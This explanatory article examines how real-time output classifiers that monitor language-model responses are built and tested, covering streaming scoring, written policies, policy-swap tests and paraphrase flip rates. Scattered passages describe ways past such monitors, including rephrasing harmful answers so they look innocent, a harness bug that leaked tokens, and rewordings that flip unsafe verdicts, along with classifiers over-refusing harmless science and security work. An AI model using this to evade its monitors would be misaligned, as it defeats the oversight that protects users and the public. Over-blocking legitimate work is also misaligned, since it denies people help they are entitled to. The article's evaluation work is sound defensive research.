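# Whether real-time output classifiers judge content or wording, and how that is tested

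## What a real-time output classifier does, and what judging content instead of wording means

A real-time output classifier is a model that reads an AI system's response while the system is still generating it, scores the text for harm, and can stop the response midway. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, use these classifiers as a second safeguard, after training the language model itself to decline harmful requests. That training sometimes fails. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and a harmless question occasionally leads to an answer that goes into dangerous detail. Many papers call these classifiers guards or guard models.

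A classifier should react to the substance of a response, but it learns from examples, and examples of harmful text tend to share words, tone and subject. A classifier that has learned only those features will cut off a legitimate answer to a chemistry student and let dangerous instructions through once somebody rephrases them.

### One response, from prompt to stop

Language models write one token at a time. A token is a piece of text about the size of a short word, and the text produced so far is a prefix of the full response. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how one openly released classifier works. The user's prompt goes to the language model and the classifier at the same time. The classifier labels the prompt, and the surrounding software uses that label to either end or continue the conversation. If the conversation continues, the language model starts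 to write, and each new token goes straight to the classifier, which returns a new verdict.

Behind the verdict stands a number. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a technical report from the company Astroware AI, define it as the probability that the response so far is unsafe, given the prompt. With r₁ … rₜ for the tokens up to position t, and in slightly simplified notation:

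pₜ = P(unsafe | prompt, r₁ … rₜ)

The simplest way to turn these scores into a decision is to set a threshold τ and stop the stream at the first t where pₜ ≥ τ. Suppose τ is 0.9 and the scores at five successive tokens are 0.02, 0.03, 0.15, 0.71 and 0.94. The stream stops at the fifth token and does not resume, whatever the later tokens would have been. Deployed systems often use a rule that is more cautious about stopping, such as waiting for two suspicious tokens in a row.

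The classifier is usually a language model much smaller than the one it monitors. Lenin and colleagues took a model with 0.8 billion parameters and replaced the part that produces words with a single linear layer that produces the score. Such a model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at token t depends only on t and the tokens before it. One pass over the text therefore yields a score for every prefix. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as its input the internal states of the model writing the response, so it doesn't need a second language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes add almost no computation, since the writing model has already computed those states.

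The score means different things in different systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the score at every prefix to predict the label of the finished response, so an early score is a forecast of whether the full response will be harmful. Lenin and colleagues trained theirs to judge the text written so far. A classifier that forecasts can stop a response before anything harmful appears, but it may also stop one that would have stayed harmless.

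Separate software acts on the classifier's verdicts. It may stop the response, replace the rest with safe text, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. Someone testing a service from outside can therefore mistake a fault in this software for a fault in the classifier. In a trial by Sharma and colleagues, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier's verdicts were correct, but an error in the surrounding system had allowed up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the response.

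### What the classifier reads, and when

An input classifier reads only the prompt, an output classifier reads only the response, and an exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt it answers. Anthropic's 2025 system combined an input classifier with an output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it by having the model answer in terms that looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question, and replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier.

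They then compared the two arrangements by red teaming, in which people try to break a system on purpose. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older arrangement had 13 serious breaches in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate, though two breaches are very few to base a rate on. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, and the new arrangement cost about 50 per cent more to run, so some of the gain may come from size. The reasoning behind the change is still hard to dispute, because whether a response that begins "here is the recipe" is harmless depends on what the user asked for.

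Reading the prompt has a drawback, though, because the prompt alone can predict the label. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) assembled about 29,000 prompts with responses to train a streaming classifier, which scores a response as the model generates it. Of the 12,837 harmful responses, 12,677 answered a harmful prompt. Of the 16,245 harmless ones, 10,154 answered a harmless prompt. A rule that used only the prompt would therefore assign the right label about 79 per cent of the time. Machine-learning researchers call a feature like this a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data and the classifier uses it in place of the content. Most of the shortcuts that concern output classifiers are stock phrases and topic words in the response itself.

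The oldest way to use an output classifier is to judge the full response once it is complete. Li and colleagues point out that the provider must then either show the text as the model writes it and withdraw it after the user has already read it, or hold the text back and make the user wait.

As a compromise, the service can hold back a short stretch of text, have the classifier check it, and release it before moving on to the next. The delay is small, but a classifier built for complete texts has to start again from the first word at each check. The Qwen team simulated this by resubmitting the growing response every 32 tokens, and computing time climbed steeply with the length of the response. With their token-by-token classifier, it rose almost linearly.

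Token-by-token scoring can react soonest, but it has the least text to go on. Half a sentence about what one needs to make a compound may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a set of directions. The loss of accuracy seems modest on ordinary test sets. The Qwen team report that their streaming classifier scores around two points lower than their full-response classifier on F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier stops harmless text or misses harmful text.

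### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two directions. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful responses that it does not flag. Lenin and colleagues tested their classifier on XSTest-Response, a set of 446 responses to questions that sound riskier than they are. Their percentages work out to these counts:

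| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 73 | 5 | 78 |
| Harmless responses | 20 | 348 | 368 |
| All responses | 93 | 353 | 446 |

The false positive rate is 20 out of 368, or 5.4 per cent, and the miss rate is 5 out of 78, or 6.4 per cent. The flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, is 93 out of 446. More than one in five of the flagged responses (20 of 93) were harmless, even though the false positive rate is only 5.4 per cent. This happens when harmless responses far outnumber harmful ones. Raising the threshold would avoid flagging some of the 20 harmless responses, but would also let through some of the 73 harmful ones that the classifier caught.

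These rates describe the classifier's performance on a particular set of texts. On another collection, WildGuardTest, the same classifier with the same thresholds had a similar false positive rate, 4.9 per cent, but missed 30.1 per cent of the harmful responses. Even the better figures call for some caution, because the company that developed the classifier produced them itself, chose the thresholds on these test sets, and wrote part of the training data in response to the classifier's errors on them.

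Error rates also do not show how a classifier reaches its decisions. If the harmful responses in a test set happen to contain certain words that the harmless ones do not, a classifier that detects those words will score as well as one that judges the content. Telling the two apart requires a test that changes the wording and the content separately.

### Two conditions

A category is a kind of content that a policy, the service's written rules, forbids. It is narrower than a topic. In the chemical-weapons policy that Sharma and colleagues use as an example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted but purifying restricted chemicals is not, though both are chemistry. Phrasing means wording, tone and stock expressions, all of which can change without changing the content. Format is the form the content takes, such as a particular language, prose, code, a table or structured data. Phrasing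 and format together make up most of what could be called the surface of a response.

Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier stops a response x and 0 if it lets x finish. For a streaming classifier, f(x) is 1 if the stopping rule is met at any token. For an exchange classifier, the prompt stays fixed throughout. A classifier that judges content should meet two conditions.

Invariance: f(T(x)) = f(x) for every change T that keeps the content. The verdict stays put when only the surface moves.

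Sensitivity means that the classifier f gives different verdicts, f(x) ≠ f(x′), to any two outputs x and x′ that have nearly the same wording but fall on opposite sides of the policy line.

Both ideas predate today's chatbots. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the invariance test from software engineering for their CheckList method, and found that one commercial sentiment classifier changed its prediction in 20.8 per cent of cases when they swapped place names. The sensitivity test comes from work on small edits that reverse the correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews negative, or the reverse, with as few changes as possible. A classifier that was right on 79.3 per cent of the originals was right on 55.7 per cent of the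 edited versions, not far above chance, though a newer kind of model did better. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such edits into a general recipe for test sets. They also warned, in a point that applies to every test of this kind, that failure shows a classifier draws the line between labels in the wrong place, but success cannot prove that it draws it correctly, because nobody can try every variation.

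### A harmless example

Lenin and colleagues mention a benign question about the toxicity of pesticides. Suppose x is a textbook-level response explaining that many insecticides disable an enzyme nerves need to end a signal, that muscles then stay stimulated, and that farm workers wear gloves for this reason. Content-preserving changes to x include a chattier tone, a polite opening sentence, a German translation, and a two-column table of the same facts. None of these gives the reader new information, so the verdict on all of them should be 0.

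A second response, x′, answers the same question at the same length and with the same technical terms, but it is operational, meaning that a reader could use it to hurt someone. The verdict on x′ should be 1, and it should still be 1 after the same changes of tone, language and layout.

Four imaginary classifiers show what each condition catches:

| What the classifier reacts to | Textbook | Textbook, reworded | Operational | Operational, reworded |
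|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The topic of poisons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A phrase that only the original operational version contains | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The content | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier that always answers "safe" and the one that blocks everything about poisons are both invariant, so they would do well in any test that consisted only of rewording, but they are useless. The third classifier passes the sensitivity test on the original pair, and its flaw shows only when the pair is reworded. A classifier with every verdict reversed would still satisfy both conditions, so ordinary error rates are needed to rule it out.

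*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes tests similar to those in the first two rows. It tested four hate-speech classifiers on 18 kinds of hateful statement and 11 kinds of harmless statement that resemble them. SiftNinja, a commercial product, let through every neutral or positive sentence about a protected group, but it also caught fewer than a quarter of the hateful statements in 17 of the 18 kinds. It caught half of the remaining kind, hate that contained a slur, and wrongly flagged most of the harmless uses of slurs, which suggests that it reacted to those words and to little else. Another of the four would have ranked as excellent on a test made up only of hateful sentences, since it caught 98.6 per cent of open expressions of hatred. Yet it recognised as harmless only 3.8 per cent of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of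 a group deserves to die.

Training data can introduce the same weakness even when its makers are trying to prevent it. The Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as a question about how to make a bomb and one about how to make a cake, so that their classifier would not treat the verb "make" as a warning sign. The pair does achieve that, but the word "bomb" still separates the two questions, so a classifier can get both right without being able to tell a historian's question about bombs from a request for instructions. A classifier can't use vocabulary to separate two responses on pesticides that contain the same words.

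They also require someone to have decided which of the two the policy forbids. For hate speech, Röttger and colleagues used only cases on which people agree. They left out humour because they found disagreement among their interviewees and in the research literature about when a joke is hateful. A provider that runs a classifier on live traffic cannot leave out the doubtful cases.

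## How the forbidden category is written down

Someone has to write down what a classifier should stop before anyone can train or test it. A phrase such as "dangerous chemistry" doesn't settle whether a lecture on nerve agents counts, so the people labeling the training examples will each decide for themselves, and the classifier will learn a mixture of their guesses. The more loosely the category is defined, the less closely the classifier can match it. Developers may name a topic and then apply a finer judgement to texts on it, write out rules and generate training examples from them, or include the policy in the classifier's input each time it classifies a text.

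### A topic first, then a finer judgement

Topics are easy to specify and easy for a classifier to learn. OpenAI's monitor for biological risks has two tiers. The first checks only whether content is about biology, and if it is, the second classifies it more finely. The first tier runs on all traffic, so it needs to use little compute. The second runs only on the biology content, so it can be slower.

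The first tier flags biology homework, as it should. A false alarm only adds the computing time of a second check, and the student still gets an answer. A miss is more serious because the second tier checks only what the first one flags. If the first tier flags a share r₁ of the harmful responses and the second catches a share r₂ of those, the monitor catches r₁ × r₂ overall. With invented values of 0.95 and 0.90, that is 85.5 per cent, and even a perfect second tier could not raise it above 95 per cent.

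The filter can safely rely on topic words as long as dangerous biology is recognizable as biology. It fails when somebody disguises the subject, so the first tier needs invariance to wording as much as any other classifier does. Everything that reaches the second tier is about biology, so the topic doesn't help separate a textbook passage from usable instructions. To separate them, the developer needs a more exact description of what is forbidden.

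### A constitution turned into training data

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues defined the forbidden category in what they called a constitution, a document in ordinary language that lists what a classifier should block and what it should allow. They used a language model to generate examples of both kinds of prompts and responses from the document, then trained their classifiers on those examples. To change the policy, a developer edits the document, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

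Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin (2026) applied the method to a much wider range of harms in *HaloGuard 1.0*. HaloGuard 1.0 classifies only prompts, but its successor for responses, HaloGuard 2.0, uses the same constitution. The constitution has 46 policies, of which 29 describe harms and 17 describe ordinary subjects such as programming, health and creative writing. These policies are divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. By the developers' count, earlier open classifiers typically had 9 to 14 categories.

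The policy for each harmful category states what is prohibited, how serious the risk is, and which legitimate uses the classifier must leave alone. Each harmful subcategory also lists the words it shares with legitimate uses and the uses a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the confusable uses include fire investigation and forensic testing. Another field covers figurative language. The violence policy has to allow for it because people talk of "killing it" in the market, but the policies on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons do not need to.

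The developers use these lists to build a harmless mirror for every harmful subcategory, keeping the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary but changing the purpose. They use so many subcategories mainly because a narrow one is easier to mirror than a broad category such as "violence". For example, a request for help setting a fire can be mirrored by a question about how investigators recognise arson. Each mirror takes one of nine angles, among them legal, historical, statistical and clinical, and must name four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or datasets. During development, a search-based check found that about 3 per cent of these references were wrong.

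The developers drew their training data from a pool that contains 155,769 of these harmless twins. A harmful prompt, its twin and all variants of either go together into the training data or the test data. Otherwise the classifier could train on one prompt in a pair and score well on the other by recognising the subject. Of the 1,259,451 prompts in the finished set, 35.0 per cent are harmful, 47.9 per cent are harmless but close to a policy line, and 17.2 per cent are ordinary requests. The near-boundary prompts teach the classifier not to flag a defensive security question, and the ordinary ones keep it from reacting to an odd format or a rough tone.

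The smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven prompt test sets, against 87.0 for the best of the other open classifiers compared. Those classifiers differ from it in size, data and base model, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the mirrors.

Mirrors can also introduce a new shortcut. If harmless examples keep mentioning statutes, historians and statistics, a classifier may learn that such words mean "safe", and an attacker can easily add them. As precautions, Sangameswaran and colleagues applied the same role-play frames, claims of authority and layouts to both halves of a pair, and counted a harmful request presented as history or fiction as harmful. Testing whether that is enough would require adding the mirrors' scholarly vocabulary to harmful prompts and checking whether the miss rate rises.

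A constitution written for prompts needs some adjustment before it can be applied to responses. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but a response that declines it or explains how investigators work is not. An innocent question can also get a harmful response if the model gives far more detail than the user asked for. Lenin and colleagues therefore labelled each response in the HaloGuard 2.0 data on its own content, regardless of the prompt's label. They also varied the depth of the harmless responses, from overview to technical detail, so that the classifier would learn how much detail each policy allows. The first version still relied largely on the prompt and needed a second round of training on matched pairs.

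### A policy supplied at run time

A constitution of this kind shapes the classifier during training, so a service with different rules needs a different classifier. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out that material suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health support platform. A single classifier could serve both if it read the policy together with the text.

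Developers have put written rules in classifiers' prompts since at least 2024. *ShieldLM* (2024) describes a classifier that gave different verdicts under loose and strict rules, and became more accurate on three outside datasets when its prompt included each dataset's own rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model with 20 billion parameters, takes a policy written by the operator and reasons through it in text before answering.

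Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and doesn't write out any reasoning. The operator puts the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The model assigns a raw score, z, to each of the two possible answers, and the safety score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score above 0.5 counts as a violation. To make the classifier use the question, Calvi and colleagues trained it on the same text under several questions. For about 4.4 million of its 54.1 million training examples, they had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it fit one category but not a neighbouring one. The rewritten text appeared once with a question about the first category, where the right answer was yes, and once with a question about the neighbouring category, where it was no, so the classifier could not get both right from the text alone.

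*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) gives the operator less freedom. It places the names and descriptions of the labels in the input, next to the text, and a model with only 0.3 billion parameters scores them all at once. The operator can combine any of four tasks, which include 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. Choosing among policies the model has already been trained on is quicker, but it doesn't cover a rule that nobody anticipated.

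Classifiers that read the policy have drawbacks. gpt-oss-safeguard writes a long chain of reasoning before each verdict, and Lenin and colleagues note that both it and Shieldstral classify only completed responses. The reasoning seems to help a little. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classifiers that reason did 3 to 4 per cent better on tests with custom policies than those that don't. WildGuard, an older classifier that can't take a policy as input, did much worse on such tests.

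### Keeping the text and changing the policy

Accepting a policy is one thing and following it another. A direct test keeps the text fixed and changes the policy. Let f(x, P) be the verdict on response x under policy P, and choose two policies such that P forbids x and P′ permits it. The classifier passes if

f(x, P) = 1 and f(x, P′) = 0

This policy-swap test changes the policy but keeps the response identical, so the response's wording cannot explain a change of verdict. It complements the invariance and sensitivity conditions, which keep the policy fixed. A classifier that applies a fixed definition of harm will fail the test, even if it does well on ordinary test sets.

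Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a version of the test in *LPG*. They took texts that broke a rule in a list and deleted only that rule, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. Separately, they shuffled the order of the rules, which should not change the verdict. Two of the entries below are for Qwen3-4B, a general language model, with and without written-out reasoning. DynaGuard-8B is a classifier built for custom policies.

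| | Verdict turned safe after the broken rule was gone | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

Of the three models, DynaGuard was the most accurate on the original lists but followed the change of policy least often. It still relied on the policy to some extent, since all three models called almost everything safe when Li, Zhao and Xiao removed the whole list. DynaGuard may have flagged text that looked bad whenever any rules were present, or it may have applied one of the remaining rules too broadly.

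These percentages may be misleading for two reasons. Rules in a real policy overlap, so "unsafe" was still the right answer if another rule covered the text. The paper's definition also leaves it unclear whether a text counts as a success if the classifier had never flagged it. If it does, a classifier that misses a lot of unsafe text will appear to follow the changed policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image classifiers, avoids the second problem by counting a pair as correct only when the classifier is right about the same image under both policies. The same rule would work for text.

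Written-out reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 64 to 82 per cent, but the researchers found that it made classifiers more than ten times slower. Their system, LPG, compresses the reasoning into ten internal steps and must name the rule that a text breaks. No two of its training examples had the same list of rules. LPG averaged 84.5 per cent accuracy on tests with supplied policies and ran about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. DynaGuard shows that an accuracy figure does not establish whether the verdict follows the policy.

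The closest published result for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard comes from Calvi and colleagues, who kept the question fixed and changed the text, rather than the reverse. For example, they might ask a classifier about physical harm in a text describing a physical assault and then in one describing a kidnapping. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard had 94.1. A classifier that flags anything unpleasant would wrongly flag the kidnapping, so doing well on the test requires some use of the question.

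However, it requires less than those scores suggest. On the validation set, which the researchers built in the same way, the right answer was yes about 62 per cent of the time, so a classifier that always answered yes would have an F1 of about 77. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 84.4 after training on the generated examples. Its precision and recall imply that it still answered yes for about half the texts where the right answer was no. Merging it with two other versions of the model reduced that to roughly one in eight. None of these tests puts the same text under two policies, and neither do the nine standard test sets on which Zaratiana and colleagues compare GLiGuard with larger classifiers, so the policy swap remains to be done for these three systems.

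A classifier's verdict can also depend on how the policy is worded. If R(P) rewrites policy P without changing its meaning, then f(x, R(P)) should equal f(x, P). *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four language models acting as judges on 150 records of AI agents at work. The judges responded strongly, and in the right direction, when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. But equivalent rewrites also changed some verdicts, and which judge was most sensitive depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four under one policy and the least steady under another. An operator who rewords a rule only for clarity may therefore change what the service blocks.

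### Where the categories blur

Even a carefully worded category can leave doubt about where it applies. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists five categories that the classifiers on recent Claude models can report: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else in the usage policy. The guide warns that harmless work in cybersecurity, life science and machine learning can trigger the first three, and that the general category can also flag harmless work. Some refusals come with no category.

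Better wording only helps up to a point. In cybersecurity, for example, code that demonstrates a flaw in a program may be the same, line for line, whether the reader means to repair the flaw or exploit it. If the policy depends on who is asking, no classifier can determine from the response alone whether it is allowed. The category for competing AI models is even harder to judge from the response, since it comes from Anthropic's commercial terms and concerns what the user intends to build. Anthropic reports low volumes of false positives for that category, for biology and for requests to reproduce reasoning, and this finding affects how it bills refusals. It doesn't include cyber or general harms in that list. A low volume may also just mean that few people send such requests, so it can't be used as a false positive rate.

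The category on reproducing the model's reasoning is unusual because it is partly about form. A user may ask Claude for a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a summary of what it did. Asking for the reasoning word for word, or in a dedicated section or data field, can lead to a refusal, even though the subject is the same. Copyright infringement, one of the 29 harmful policies in the HaloGuard constitution, is also partly about form, since a close copy of a text may infringe where a summary of the same facts would not.

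For such categories, rewording a response can legitimately change the verdict. The verdict has to stay the same only when the rewording preserves the content as the policy defines it, and summarizing a transcript may not do that. Anyone who tests a classifier by rewording responses has to read the policy first and decide which rewordings should make no difference.

### When the test set follows another policy

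Every test set also reflects a policy, even if its makers never wrote one down. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their classifier and compared each with their constitution. They judged that 66.6 per cent were real mistakes by the classifier, 19.4 per cent involved a wrong label in the test set, and 18.1 per cent arose because the test set and the constitution differed on what counts as harmful. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some errors had two causes.

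Correcting wrong labels does not settle disagreements over policy, which remain even if everyone has applied their own rules properly. Under the HaloGuard constitution, for example, a rude response is safe if it gives no dangerous help, but the same response would be labelled harmful in a test set for toxic language. Lenin and colleagues left one such test set out of their evaluation for that reason. A classifier that takes its policy at run time could be given the test set's own rules, which may be why ShieldLM improved when it received them.

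Both kinds of error put a ceiling on measured accuracy. If 66.6 per cent of the errors were real mistakes, then in the other 33.4 per cent the classifier followed its constitution and was marked wrong. For a classifier with a measured accuracy of 85 per cent and the same mixture of errors, about 5 of the 15 missing points would come from the test set, so one that followed the constitution perfectly would score at most 95. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the review looked only at errors. The classifier may have agreed with other wrong labels, and a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on those too. A classifier that scores above the ceiling must have learned the test set's mistakes or the policy of the people who made it.

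The earlier review of HaloGuard 1.0 is more favourable to the classifier. Sangameswaran and colleagues examined 1,420 of its errors on prompts and attributed 51.5 per cent to wrong labels. Wrong labels accounted for 77 per cent of its apparent misses, including a request for a joke about men and one for a plan for world domination, but only 3 per cent of its false positives. Correcting the labels raised F1 from 0.909 to 0.953 and lowered the miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 per cent.

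The developers are too generous in calling the corrected figures a conservative lower bound. They call them that because errors they had not reviewed or could not settle still count against the classifier. But they did not review the verdicts that agreed with the test set, where a wrong label would have counted in the classifier's favour, so the corrections could only help it. They also judged which labels were wrong by the same constitution that had generated the training data. The review had no separate category for policy disagreements, and some of the 51.5 per cent probably belong there, since a stricter policy might well object to jokes about men. A fairer review would also sample the verdicts that matched the test set, and would hide the classifier's answer from reviewers until they had given their own.

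## Whether a verdict survives rewording

Once a policy specifies which changes of wording should not affect the verdict, a tester can check the invariance condition by rewording a response in several ways that keep its meaning, running the classifier on every version, and looking for verdicts that change. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this with six openly released classifiers in *Guarding the Meaning*, and then trained the classifiers to score more consistently.

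### Scoring a paraphrase set

A paraphrase set is a response together with rewordings that have the same meaning. Pinneri and Louizos generated the responses with a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, using prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups. The same model then reworded each response, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. It also compared each rewording with the original, and the researchers kept only those it judged equivalent.

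The classifier scored the original and every rewording that was left. The score in this study is the probability that a response is safe, and anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. A label flip occurs when a rewording lands on the other side of 0.5 from the original. The label flip rate is the share of originals with at least one such rewording:

label flip rate = originals with at least one flip / all originals

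Pinneri and Louizos calculated the flip rate separately for three bands of the original response's score. A tiny change in score can flip the verdict on a response that scores 0.52, but only a large change can flip the verdict on one that scores 0.10, so a flip from 0.10 is more worrying. In the table, "8B" means 8 billion parameters.

| Classifier | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 and above) |
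|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Between 36 and 75 per cent of the responses that a classifier had confidently scored as unsafe had at least one rewording that it scored as safe. Fewer than 1 per cent of the confidently safe responses flipped to unsafe. Because of how the rate is calculated, these figures do not show that rewording easily disguises harmful text but hardly ever makes harmless text look harmful.

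### What the flip rate counts

Pinneri and Louizos report percentages without the number of responses in each band, but those numbers can be roughly inferred. A rate of 35.71 per cent fits 5 out of 14, or a multiple such as 10 out of 28, and 53.12 per cent fits 17 out of 32. A rate of 0.06 per cent requires more than 1,500 responses, because one flip among fewer would give a higher rate. The confidently unsafe bands therefore seem to contain tens of responses and the confidently safe bands well over a thousand. If the 35.71 per cent does come from 5 out of 14, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 61 per cent.

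Such unequal groups can produce the contrast by themselves. When Pinneri and Louizos split the responses at 0.5 instead of into three bands, the larger Llama Guard flipped on 59.09 per cent of those it had scored unsafe and 0.54 per cent of those it had scored safe. The smallest count that fits 59.09 per cent is 13 out of 22. Suppose there were also 2,000 responses scored safe, of which 11 flipped. Then 24 out of 2,022 responses, or 1.2 per cent, would have flipped in total. About as many would have flipped in one direction as in the other, but the percentages would differ widely because one group is so much smaller. Similar numbers of flips in each direction are what one would expect if an original and its rewording were interchangeable, since a pair would then be as likely to go from unsafe to safe as the reverse.

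The study's summary figure averages the three bands with equal weight, which gives the larger Llama Guard a flip rate of 44.5 per cent, even though nearly all the responses probably fall in the band where the rate is 0.25 per cent.

A flip can also correct a mistake, because the bands depend on the classifier's own score, not on whether the response is harmful. This happens when the classifier wrongly scores a harmless original as unsafe and then scores a rewording as safe. *FormInv* (2026), which tests language models on reworded mathematics, avoids this problem by counting only the statements that a model judged correctly in their standard wording. It also reports true and false statements separately. Claude Haiku turned from right to wrong on at least one rewording for 39.6 per cent of true theorems but 14.6 per cent of false statements. The equivalent for a classifier would be two flip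 rates, one for harmful responses that it had caught and one for harmless responses that it had let through.

The label flip rate also grows with the number of rewordings. If each has an independent chance q of flipping the verdict, the chance of at least one flip in k rewordings is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each rewording has a 2 per cent chance of flipping the verdict, five rewordings give a flip rate of 10 per cent and fifteen give 26 per cent, even though the classifier is equally stable in both cases. A flip rate of 50 per cent with fifteen rewordings could mean that each rewording has a 4.5 per cent chance of flipping the verdict, or that half the responses flip every time and the other half never do. Those are very different faults, but they produce the same flip rate. Pinneri and Louizos give no fixed size for their generated sets, and filtering would leave some sets larger than others.

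Using the same number of rewordings for every prompt and reporting the outcomes in more detail would solve most of this. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested language models on prompts about subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, giving them five rewordings of each prompt and sorting the sets by outcome. On average, all five responses were safe in 53.2 per cent of sets, all five were unsafe in 21.4 per cent, and the rest were mixed. A single flip rate would have grouped the all-unsafe sets with the all-safe ones. Reporting the share of individual rewordings that flip would also help, since that figure doesn't rise just because a tester generates more of them.

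Net changes in accuracy cannot replace either measure. *Say It Another Way* (2025), an audit of language models, points out that flips in opposite directions can cancel, so a test for a consistent shift may find nothing even though many individual answers have changed. A classifier could keep the same false positive rate while blocking a different set of harmless responses after each rewording.

Some verdicts change even when the text does not. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this for language models that act as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed between 0.13 and 0.24 per cent of its verdicts on identical input, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 per cent. A small classifier that computes a score directly should vary much less, but a tester still needs to run the same text twice to find out. The study of policy wording in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* did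 so and subtracted the result:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on identical input

Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, on top of the share that changed on reruns alone. Pinneri and Louizos report no comparable baseline for reruns.

### Whether the rewordings mean the same

The flip rate is only as reliable as the filter that removes rewordings with a different meaning. In this study, the same 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rewordings and filtered them.

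Pinneri and Louizos tested it on STS-B, a set of 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They treated a rating of 4 or more as equivalent, which allows for minor differences. The model accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 met that standard, a precision of 64 per cent. When they kept only the verdicts to which the model assigned a probability of at least 0.95, precision rose to 83 per cent. At 0.98 it reached 92 per cent, but the model then found only 6.5 per cent of the equivalent pairs.

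The paper's main text cites a precision of over 90 per cent, which the judge reaches only with the strictest cut-offs or if a similarity rating of 3 counts as similar enough. Pinneri and Louizos describe the probability cut-off as optional and do not state which one they applied to the sets used to calculate the flip rates.

The 64 per cent may still make the filter look worse than it was in use. Only a quarter of the STS-B pairs were equivalent, whereas a model asked to reword a sentence probably succeeds most of the time. If 90 per cent of the candidates kept the original meaning and the judge made errors at the same rates as on STS-B, about 98 per cent of the rewordings it accepted would keep that meaning. The true figure is likely to be lower, because a failed paraphrase is harder to spot than a pair of unrelated sentences. The test counts a response if the verdict changes for even one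 rewording. If 2 per cent of rewordings change the meaning, a set of fifteen has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one that does.

Some of the published examples change the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 on the larger Llama Guard and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90, but the second excludes only unauthorised people. When a formal statement that some people must return to their "respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The literal content is close, but the second sentence is a familiar taunt, and a classifier applying a hate speech policy has to judge tone too. Other examples are failures by the classifier. A statement that a foreign flag should not be flown kept its meaning when it was reworded as pirate talk, yet its score rose from 0.21 to 0.85.

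Pinneri and Louizos also wrote two sets of paraphrases by hand, one of ways to decline a request and one of ways to agree with a user, and checked the meanings themselves. The larger Llama Guard gave each refusal an average score above 0.95 across all the prompts they tried. But for most of the refusals, the score differed from the original refusal's by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. Bad paraphrases are therefore not the only cause of the problem, though measuring the largest difference over many prompts picks out rare failures.

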